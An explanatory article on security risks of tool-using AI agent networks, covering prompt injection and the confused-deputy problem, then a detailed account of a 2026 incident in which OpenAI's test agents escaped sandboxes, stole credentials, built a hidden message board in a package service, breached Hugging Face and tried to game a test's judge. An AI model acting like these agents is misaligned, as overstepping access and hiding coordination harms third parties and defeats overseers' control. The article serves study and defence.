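# Security risks of networks of AI agents with tools

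## Agents, tools and the security terms this subject uses

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, carrying them out through software tools and reading the results. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one short piece (a *token*) at a time. It can only write text on its own, so it needs tools to open web pages, run code, send email, query a database or hand part of a job to another agent. An agent network is a group of agents that affect one another through messages, shared files, shared services or delegated tasks.

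Such systems raise security questions because an agent may read material that strangers wrote while it has access to private systems, often with nobody approving each step. In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST asked for evidence about threats to agents in general and, in a separate question, about threats specific to systems of several agents (*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026). *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among the replies that agents bring new threats, and that the established principles of computer security still apply but need adapting. The subject therefore takes most of its terms from computer security.

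### How an agent works

The word "agent" has no settled definition, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. Most descriptions nevertheless agree on an agent's parts. A layer of ordinary software around the model, called the *harness*, supplies the model's instructions, tools, memory and permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the model and harness work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

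The harness combines the user's request, its own standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the *prompt*, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a *tool call*, which is structured text that names a tool and the inputs for it. A tool call does nothing until the harness reads it and runs the tool. The harness then appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole text to the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of rounds, until the model replies with a final answer.

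The model works from the prompt, which combines material from many sources and has a maximum length, the *context window*. When a conversation nears that limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, warn that any such trimming may remove a safety rule given at the start of the conversation. Many agents also have long-term memory, which consists of notes that the harness saves and adds to later prompts. A false or hostile note can therefore affect a task weeks after its source is gone.

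Some permissions are only text given to the model, while others are enforced by software that blocks a forbidden action whatever the model writes. Codex uses both kinds. Its harness inserts a message about which folders the model may write to, whether it has network access and when it should ask the user first. Its enforced limits cover the tool that runs commands on the user's machine, but Bolin notes that tools from other suppliers must enforce their own. An agent that is tightly confined when it uses one tool may therefore be barely confined when it uses another.

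### One meeting, two agents

Suppose Ana asks her assistant agent to book an hour next week with Ben, who works for another firm. The assistant delegates the calendar search to a second agent, which her company runs for all its staff.

1. Ana types her request, and the harness adds it to the assistant's standing instructions.
2. The assistant opens Ben's latest email to see which days suit him. *Outside text enters.* Words that Ben chose now sit in the same prompt as Ana's, and anyone who can write to her inbox could have put words there.
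3. The assistant asks the calendar agent for a free hour. *Another agent's message enters* the calendar agent's prompt. The calendar agent has no contact with Ana and knows only the assistant's version of what she wants.
4. The calendar agent calls its calendar tool. *A credential enters*: the harness attaches a digital token that entitles the holder to read calendars.
5. The tool returns a week of appointments. *Outside text enters* again, because strangers wrote some of the invitations, titles and notes included.
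6. The calendar agent replies that Tuesday at ten is free. *Another agent's message enters*, this time into the assistant's prompt. If something in the appointments distorted the reply, the assistant has no sign of it.
7. The assistant sends Ben the invitation. *A credential enters* once more, one that lets the assistant write in Ana's name.

Like most such tasks, this one ends without anything going wrong. But an errand that would take a person two minutes has crossed six points where somebody has to decide what to trust. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), calls these crossings trust boundaries. It recommends that designers treat all text from unvetted sources as hostile and check the model's output before anything executes it.

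How much damage a bad decision can do depends largely on step 4. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, includes an example of excessive access in which a calendar bot can read everyone's meetings when it needs only the requesting user's. The guidance adds that if one agent fully trusts another, whoever compromises the trusted agent can affect both. Ana's company runs both of her agents, but if Ben's firm had its own agent and it negotiated a meeting time with Ana's, no single operator would control the whole exchange.

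### Terms from computer security

The token in step 4 is a *credential*, meaning a password, key or token that proves to a system that its holder may act. The system checks the credential, not the person or program presenting it, so a stolen token still works and actions taken with it look legitimate in the logs.

A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting other systems. Developers run agents in sandboxes for everyday work and for tests. Few sandboxes are completely isolated, because an agent that writes software usually needs to download other people's code, and the sandbox is also software that can have flaws.

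A *vulnerability* is a flaw that weakens security, and an *exploit* is a way of using it. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists and even a fully updated system is exposed. NIST's glossary defines a *zero day attack* as one that exploits a previously unknown flaw in hardware, firmware or software.

In *lateral movement*, an intruder moves from the first system they enter to others on the same network, because the first rarely holds what they want. MITRE's *Lateral Movement*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of security techniques, notes that intruders may do this with legitimate credentials and the network's own tools, which makes them harder to detect.

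The standard precaution is *least privilege*, which NIST's glossary defines as restricting access to the minimum necessary for the assigned task. For Ana's errand, that might mean a token that shows only when she is free next week. The principle is old and hardly anyone disputes it, but it fits agents badly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several US universities, explains why. A phone app performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent receives its task in everyday language, and the task may change as the work proceeds, so a person or program has to repeatedly work out the right permissions from that description.

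Much of the evidence on what agents can do comes from *capture-the-flag tests*, which human security specialists also use for training and competition. The organisers build a system with deliberate weaknesses and hide a short string of text, the flag, inside it. Players prove they got in by producing the flag. This makes scoring simple and hard to dispute, but players know beforehand that a way in exists, while attackers on a real network don't.

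### Why a language model can take data for a command

The assistant is supposed to treat Ben's email as data to read and use. If the email contained an instruction to forward Ana's other messages and the assistant did so, that would be *prompt injection*, in which an agent reads text as data but obeys it as an instruction. The injection is *indirect* when the text arrives through a page, file, email or tool result and the attacker never addresses the agent directly.

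Older systems had a similar problem. Telephone networks once carried their control signals on the same line as the voices, so a caller who could whistle the right tone could operate the switch. The fix was to move the control signals to a separate channel, as Bruce Schneier recounts in his blog post *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). Computer memory also holds programs and data together. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes how operating systems mark some areas of memory as writable and others as executable, so that text an attacker plants in a writable area cannot run as a program. Databases have a comparable protection, which passes a user's entry separately from the command.

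No equivalent is in wide use for language models. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes this to how the models work. He explains that a database handles the commands it executes differently from the values it stores, while a language model only predicts the next token from a run of text. In his example, a recruiting system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. The model receives both the request and the hidden line as text, and either can influence what it writes next.

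Developers label the parts of a prompt to show which words came from the developer, the user or a tool, and models are trained to give them different weight. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how these labels affect the model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each label in turn and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from that activity alone. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the trace that the label left. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening and found that its results depended on what the text sounded like and barely on the label. On average, the classifier gave the model's own reasoning an 85 percent probability of being reasoning with the original labels, 83 percent with no labels, and 85 percent when the entire conversation was labelled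 as the user's words.

That conversation was a case study on one small open model, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with the classifier's reading, from 2 percent in the lowest band to 70 percent in the highest. This is good evidence that the confusion is related to injection, though it does not rule out other causes.

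How well a model separates instructions from data can also be measured from its outputs alone. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes building the separation into the model's architecture, uses a test by Zverev and colleagues with 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The tester adds an unrelated instruction to either the part of the prompt meant for instructions or the part meant for data. A model scores well if it carries out the added instruction when it is in the instruction part but not when it is in the data part.

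People disagree about whether better training or better architecture will ever solve the problem. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will fix it completely, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model. Even if models could tell data from instructions perfectly, somebody would still have to decide which instructions found in data an agent should follow, because users often want it to follow some of them. For example, a coding agent would be of little use if it ignored the installation steps in a project's documentation.

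Injection does the most harm when the agent has more authority than the person who wrote the text. Security engineers call this situation the *confused deputy*, a term from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, customers could run a compiler (a program that translates code) and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrote it. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it could not distinguish the authority it held for its own purposes from the authority the customer had given it.

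Hardy's remedy was to tie each request to its own permission, so that customers could name only files they were allowed to change. This works for ordinary software, but David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable" deputy because no fix inside the model can separate the different parties it acts for. He concludes that designers should limit what a confused model can do. In Ana's case, the calendar agent is the deputy. If it can read every calendar in the company, a stranger's invitation might get it to disclose the director's appointments, which the stranger could not have opened.

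### Three sources of harm

In all these examples, somebody tricks the agent. Most of the older research on agent security is about this kind of *outside manipulation*, which can work even when the model is well behaved. Ana's assistant might send her mail to a thief while trying to help her.

An agent can also do harm without an attacker, by *overstepping* while it pursues its task. For example, if the calendar agent's token has expired, it might log in with a colleague's password that it finds in a shared file so that it can keep looking for a free hour. NIST's call for evidence lists such behaviour by uncompromised models separately from attacks. As an example of specification gaming, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that is told to maximise a system's running time and switches off security updates because they require restarts. Specification gaming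 is usually called reward hacking when the goal is a score in training or testing.

*Group effects* arise when agents influence one another until the group does something that no one assigned to any of them. If fifty assistants each reserve three provisional slots as a precaution, the company's calendar is full by noon and every assistant responds by reserving more. The agencies' guidance describes a more serious hypothetical scenario, in which a small flaw in coordination leads agents to pass vague subtasks back and forth until the system is under strain. Some agents then begin to produce false results, and others accept those results as true. How often real networks behave in such ways is an empirical question.

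The distinction matters for defence because a filter that looks for hostile text won't stop an agent that oversteps unprompted. Limits on what an agent can do work whatever the cause, which is the main argument of *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*. But these limits apply to one action at a time, so they would not have stopped the fifty assistants, each of which was allowed to reserve a slot. Real cases also combine causes. In the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and worked together.

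Every kind of public evidence used to identify which source was involved has a weakness. Reconstructed incidents involve real systems, but they depend on the logs that companies kept and chose to disclose. People who observe agents in public use often cannot tell what an agent's owner told it to do. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, but they use simplified settings, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour under evaluation. Threat models establish what could happen, but not how often it does. The results of tests of defences depend on how hard the attacker tries. Ye and colleagues cite work in which human testers nearly always broke models that had near-perfect scores on standard benchmarks.

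## How OpenAI's test agents came to breach Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. They had been assigned ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They worked in sandboxes without direct internet access. OpenAI had turned off many of the safeguards it applies to its public products to measure the most the models could do. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, and an unreleased internal research model, which was responsible for most of the activity.

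The fullest account is the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published on August 26. It is based on OpenAI's own records, and CrowdStrike, a security firm engaged by OpenAI, helped validate the key findings. Hugging Face has its own records of the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. According to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators concentrated on July 7 to 13 and did not examine the earlier incidents in training or the later break-in at OpenAI itself. The public depends almost entirely on OpenAI for information about those events.

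### Notes in a package service

Agents in OpenAI's sandboxes could download third-party software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Artifactory fetched the packages from the internet, so the agents could install them without going online themselves. Many of the agents logged in to Artifactory with the same credential.

The events that led to the breach began in training, before any of the agents had reached ExploitGym. On May 8, an agent without internet access received a spreadsheet task that linked to files on Google Drive. It could not open the files, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. After working on the problem for a long time, the agent attacked the package service to try to get online. The attack failed but left a file behind.

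Four days later, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It deliberately left a note in the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. The package service became an *improvised message board*, a shared service that agents turn into a communication channel without permission. They built it without exploiting a flaw, because the shared credential already let each agent write files where the others could read them.

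OpenAI gives two different starting dates for this behaviour. The narrative in the technical report begins with the file of May 8, but the table of events at the end dates the first known instance to April 20, when agents wrote an earlier file. OpenAI does not explain what that earlier agent was doing. The behaviour therefore began at least eighteen days before OpenAI's narrative does, though a single file is much less than a message board.

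By May 26, partly using information from the message board, agents had also found a flaw that let them make the package service fetch outside web pages. On the same day, agents in an unrelated run with filtered web access found six publicly exposed Hugging Face user credentials. They used these to create a repository on the site and set up a relay for their web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this run was connected to the July breach. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

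### An alert, an outage and a restart

On June 26, agents taking the ExploitGym test used a previously unknown flaw in the package service to give their ordinary shared credential administrator rights. They created their own administrator accounts and installed add-ons that let them run commands on the service.

The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the package service to post messages to each other and to get into the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents continued for another week, until their traffic overloaded the package service and took it down late on July 4.

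OpenAI responded much more strongly to the outage than it had to the alert. On July 5 its responders found the unauthorised account and the add-ons, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the flaw. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6 and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7.

It is harder to establish how much OpenAI understood when it restarted the tests. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, even though an internal team had seen it in May and the responders had identified it on June 27.

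Accounts of OpenAI's August talk at Black Hat, a security conference, give a different impression. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI cleared the board as part of the repair, and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that it deleted the messages. OpenAI's later blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes the clearing as a side effect of the rebuild. If the blog post is right, the responders wiped the board without knowing what it was, and so had no reason to check whether the agents could build another.

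### Five days in July

The agents were back online almost at once. At 00:06 on July 8 (all times are UTC), one of them reached a public website through the rebuilt package service. By that afternoon they had a new message board, which used a different feature of the service and was better organised than the old one. On July 9 two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes. OpenAI's network controls stopped one of these agents from reaching the internet until it used another previously unknown flaw in the package service to get around them.

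The agents then turned to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold material about their test. They first took over an application that a customer was running on the servers of Modal, a cloud computing company. The application hosted a related test called CyberGym, and anyone could use it without proving their identity. The agents used it as their base for the attack.

The technical report gives a timeline of what followed. A *worker* here is a program on Hugging Face's servers that processes datasets, and a *cluster* is a group of machines managed together.

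| Time (UTC) | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| July 10, 09:41 | Found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face and shared them on the board |
| July 11, 04:35 | Uploaded a dataset designed to exploit an unknown flaw in Hugging Face's processing software |
| July 11, 04:38 | Received internal settings, including credentials, from a production worker |
| July 11, 05:04 | Posted those credentials on the board |
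| July 11, 16:07 | Ran a command of their own on a worker for the first time, through a second unknown flaw |
| July 11, around midnight | Obtained administrator-level access to view one cluster |
| July 12, early morning | Started their own privileged programs in two other connected clusters |
| July 12, 17:28 | Copied a large private CyberGym file into OpenAI's research environment |
| July 13, 00:50 | Downloaded private source code |

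The first leak took three minutes from upload to result. The agents went from controlling a single worker to having administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours, most of which fell on a Saturday.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an online replay built from the logs, contains 17,613 actions the agents took between July 9 and 13. Most of them failed, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show 7,677 actions on July 11, about 44 percent of the total, and 3,779 on July 9, when the agents were still working from the Modal customer's application. This explains why Hugging Face dates the attack from July 9 and OpenAI dates the breach from July 11.

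### What the agents reached

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and gained full control of at least one production machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They also collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts, the company's internal messaging system and its virtual private network (VPN), which gives staff remote access to internal systems. They used the VPN credential to add the Modal customer's application to Hugging Face's private network, which got them past the protection around the company's source code.

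The most alarming step for users of Hugging Face's software came on July 13, when agents changed a private code repository, proposed the change for inclusion and triggered the automated tests for new code. A person or program then closed the proposal, and the change never reached a release. If it had, the breach could have spread to people with no connection to either company.

GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part than the research model. Its agents read the board, but one also reproduced the exploit on another worker, and another copied a few rows of private data into a public dataset. Its involvement matters because it is a commercial product, although the agents in the breach ran without the safeguards that its customers encounter.

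In a July 28 update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account as a relay and one for storage, and only read from the other two. OpenAI had found no wider damage to those services. The agents did not compromise Modal's own platform and controlled only what belonged to its customer. OpenAI also reported that models had entered a few more accounts during other tests.

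How destructive the agents seem inside Hugging Face depends partly on which of their actions one emphasizes. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical timeline, told Forlini that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it made a potentially destructive request to the cloud provider, it used a setting that only simulates the result. But the agents were less cautious elsewhere in the attack, where they actually started privileged programs in production clusters and altered a repository.

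### Hugging Face finds an intruder

Hugging Face detected the attack from several related security signals in its own monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort through them. By then the agents had been inside for about three days, according to Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services*. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and informed the police. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that weekend coverage had been weaker.

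Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack. The company reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It said it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site, and that its published software was clean. OpenAI's later list of what the agents took is considerably longer and includes dozens of keys for outside services. The two lists do not contradict each other, since Hugging Face had said it was still assessing the breach. Hugging Face eventually had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, Mexico Business News reports, so the breach was more serious than the early description suggested.

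To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face's staff wanted language models to read more than 17,000 logged events, many of which contained real attack commands. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which Hugging Face had not foreseen. The filters could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from someone planning one. Forlini later reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished in hours what it estimated would usually take days.

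Running the model on its own machines also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials within Hugging Face. The company advised other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. It added that it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models, and the case does not support that argument. Attackers could easily get past a filter that allowed every request with a plausible story about an investigation. A provider could instead verify defenders in advance. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users, but only after the attack.

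In its first account, Hugging Face also suggested that the attacker might be using a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model with none. In fact, OpenAI had reduced the safeguards itself for a test.

### OpenAI finds its own agents

On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the breach as a worried customer, to ask whether the attacker had reached any OpenAI data.

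Meanwhile, OpenAI's own agents were still active. On July 13 they had again taken control of the package service, through another unknown flaw. On July 19 they broke out of it into the surrounding research infrastructure using a recently published flaw in Linux, the operating system on those machines. They gained administrator access to a cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the security tool that OpenAI used for monitoring. In a separate run on the same day, a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential, which shows that an agent given clean instructions can still use the results of an earlier break-in.

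The alert that ended the episode came at 12:03 that day and concerned this activity, not the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's event table, the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. An agent solved one of the exercises in the intended way at 17:34, and responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach on July 20, more or less by accident. Its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because an attacker had stolen them. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. That day, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed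 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI disclosed its responsibility on July 21. By July 25, it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

OpenAI's first disclosure, in July, described a single escape, in which models under test used a great deal of computation to get out of a "highly isolated environment". The August report shows that agents had been getting online on and off since May. The July disclosure also stated that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally, but gave no date. Reuters soon reported that the agents had gone unidentified as the attacker for about a week, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community*. OpenAI told Reuters that its story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not name them, according to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI's own chronology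 supports Reuters on the length of the delay, because it shows that the breach ended on July 13 and that OpenAI learned a week later that its agents were responsible.

### The missed warnings

OpenAI acknowledged in two publications on August 26 that it had early warnings. The technical report says that, with the benefit of hindsight, these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The accompanying blog post goes further and says they "should have" done so.

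The alert of June 27 is the hardest of these to excuse. It came two weeks before the breach, and the responders who investigated it found both the message board and the route into the network. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) focuses on the decision not to stop the run and on the observation in late May. In OpenAI's defence, the attack came from runs that started after the rebuild, so stopping one run in June would have helped only if somebody had also asked why the agents were talking to one another. But OpenAI had a second chance to ask after the outage a week later, and it restarted the tests within three days.

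An outside researcher later found even earlier signs of trouble. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller told Reuters that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts by May 13 and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. He said OpenAI missed an opportunity to prevent the July attack by failing to notice this. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May 13 event in its technical report. The report describes an agent using one exposed credential that day to look for a missing file, but other researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the probing went further. Neither they nor OpenAI found any sign that it led to a breach or was part of the July incident. This made it a weaker warning than the June alert, because someone would first have had to recognise it as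 more than a search for a file.

The most serious accusation is against OpenAI's management. *The New York Times* reported on September 29 that two employees had told senior executives, months before the breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees are anonymous, but the reporters saw the messages. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the story and calls for the management to be replaced. If the report is accurate, executives chose to continue without proper monitoring after hearing the objection, so they cannot credibly claim that the problem was clear only in hindsight.

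OpenAI has responded to the monitoring criticism by saying that its current system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI tested the system on an incident it had already studied. Staff also have to act on an alert, and on June 27 the run continued even though an alert had reached the right people.

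### Criticism of the disclosure

Some critics objected more to how OpenAI talked about the breach than to the breach itself. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, described the first announcement as "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Critics suspected that OpenAI might not mind the publicity because it sells powerful models. Executives at other companies pressed for details, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked for "radical transparency" and for $100 million of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

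The August report met many of these demands but left gaps. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. Without the prompt, outsiders cannot check how clearly the instructions ruled out attacks on other systems. The report's table of key technical events also lists minor steps by the agents to the minute but omits the June 27 alert and the observation in May, which appear only in the narrative.

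Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside reconstruction dated September 25 and based on traces the agents left in public, adds that the agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face and searched its internal messages for information about their test. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. Whether anyone broke the law is uncertain. Hutchins noted that computer crime depends on *knowingly* breaking into a system, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack anybody.

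### How much of it was new

Many security specialists recognised most of what they saw in the breach. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written while OpenAI was still investigating, concludes that "the techniques were mundane; the autonomy was not" and classes the escape as an ordinary failure of containment. Elastic, which sells security software and so has a commercial reason to say so, likewise called the path through Hugging Face "familiar" and noted that its own detection rules already watch for such behaviour.

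The details that emerged in August strengthen this view. OpenAI gave many agents one shared credential with permission to write files, without which the message board in May could not have existed. Its supposedly isolated sandboxes depended on a service that was connected to the internet. Users of Hugging Face had left working passwords in public, and a Modal customer had left an application open. Willison notes from the Black Hat talk that some of OpenAI's automated accounts had far more authority than they needed. The principle of least privilege applies to most of these failures.

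Ordinary precautions would not have covered everything, however. OpenAI's publications describe at least six previously unknown flaws, four in the package service and two in Hugging Face's software. A company's only defense against such flaws is to arrange its systems so that one broken part does not expose the rest, and neither company had done this well enough. Skilled human intruders also find unknown flaws, but rarely so many in a few weeks while trying thousands of other approaches that fail. Forlini quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that agents sharply increase the number of paths an attacker can test and the speed at which new attempts replace failed ones.

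SANS also advised readers to treat OpenAI's story as marketing until an independent source corroborated it. Independent sources have now corroborated the central facts. Hugging Face had documented the intrusion before OpenAI claimed responsibility for it, and METR and Redwood Research read the agents' records. The familiar failures explain most of how far the agents got, but not why agents that were taking a test attacked another company or why hundreds of them joined in.

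## How and why the agents in that breach worked together

The best evidence on why the agents acted this way comes from the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. The three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, visited OpenAI's offices three times in July and August. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board, which had 1.2 million entries. Most of these entries were pieces of files that agents had split to fit on the board. Once the pieces were put back together, the board held more than 70,000 messages and files, which about 1,200 agents had sent in under a week. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

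OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each of them isolated, so only a small share used the board. Nobody had given them a joint task. Cotra (2026) had expected a few separate escapes by agents that wanted to steal the answers to their test (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). But the agents worked out the answers within hours and attacked Hugging Face anyway. They did so because of how they believed the test would score them.

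### A test with impossible tasks

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks, each built around a real flaw in a real program. The agent receives the program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. That input may only crash the program, so the agent has to turn it into a working exploit that runs code with privileges the agent shouldn't have. The agent proves it has done this by retrieving a flag.

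To pass, an agent must capture the flag by using the assigned flaw. A second AI agent, the judge, reads the record of the attempt and decides whether it did. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, captured 210 flags, but only 120 of them through the assigned flaw. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226, including 157 through the assigned flaw. When an agent captured the flag another way, it had usually come across a more useful flaw nearby. More rarely, it decided that the assigned flaw was unusable and looked for a new way in, as happened on a larger scale in July.

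These were the paper's two best results, with two hours for each task and the programs' standard defences turned off. When the researchers turned the defences on and repeated the successful tasks, Mythos Preview still solved 45 and GPT-5.5 solved 21.

Some of the tasks have no solution. It is often hard to tell whether a flaw can be exploited, and Wang and colleagues did not have a known exploit for every task. According to Redwood Research, the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the assigned flaw. In OpenAI's own results, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent.

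These figures don't quite match, since 30 percent of 898 is about 270 tasks. OpenAI may have counted any correct flag, however the agent got it. OpenAI's version of the test had no judge.

The agents did not know that. Their instructions said that they would fail if they used any flaw but the assigned one, and they had read the ExploitGym paper. Within an hour of the main board's first message, an agent suggested that they could calculate the flags from public information. *Brief independent investigation* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they had a cheat that worked for every task. Any of them could have submitted a calculated flag and received full marks, but they concluded that a judge would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They used the word "poisoned" for an agent that had already seen its flag, because they thought the judge would hold this against it even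 if it later found a proper solution.

That mistake was understandable. In the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that the published code for ExploitGym includes such a judge. The agents spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI wasn't running, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

### One request for help

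The agent that founded the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. The flaw it was assigned affected only output that the program threw away, so it could never lead to the flag. While looking for another route, the agent found that it could write short entries in the package service, which other agents were also using. About seven hours later, at about 23:00 on July 8, it posted a request for ideas, having decided that its task was impossible.

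Unknown to the founder, other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier. The founder's board grew much faster. After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one new arrival wrote in its reasoning. Newcomers often understood very terse messages at once, which the investigators suggest was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models and were working on similar tasks. The founder never seems to have realised what it had started, and supposed that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

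Most early messages were questions, but later the agents mainly shared information and ideas. The investigators' automated count found about 37,000 messages that shared information or ideas, 19,000 that asked questions or made requests, and fewer than 4,000 that coordinated work. By this measure, the board resembled a technical forum more than a chain of command, although a few orders can direct a lot of work.

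### Names, mailboxes and vetoes

The agents made up rules for the board as they ran into problems. They needed names to reply to one another, and many based theirs on their task numbers. These names also helped agents with the same task find each other and form teams.

As the board filled up, agents found it slow to read the whole list of entries. On the evening of July 9, one of them opened a mailbox, a separate folder for messages addressed to it, but no other agent ever posted there. Five hours later a different agent opened its own mailbox, apparently independently, and its teammates used it. By the next day agents elsewhere on the board were deliberately copying the mailboxes, and by July 13 they had put about 19,500 messages in them.

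Shared tools and files caused more serious problems, because one agent could ruin another's work by changing them. Agents began to name an owner for each shared item, declare a *hold* when others should leave it alone, and invite a *veto* before a risky step. In one case, the owner of a file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate looked up how the group had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, and restored a copy only after nobody objected. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate for taking over.

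The rules did not always work well. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about forty seconds for a veto and then went ahead. Others ignored holds, and agents whose work they had overwritten complained about it in their reasoning.

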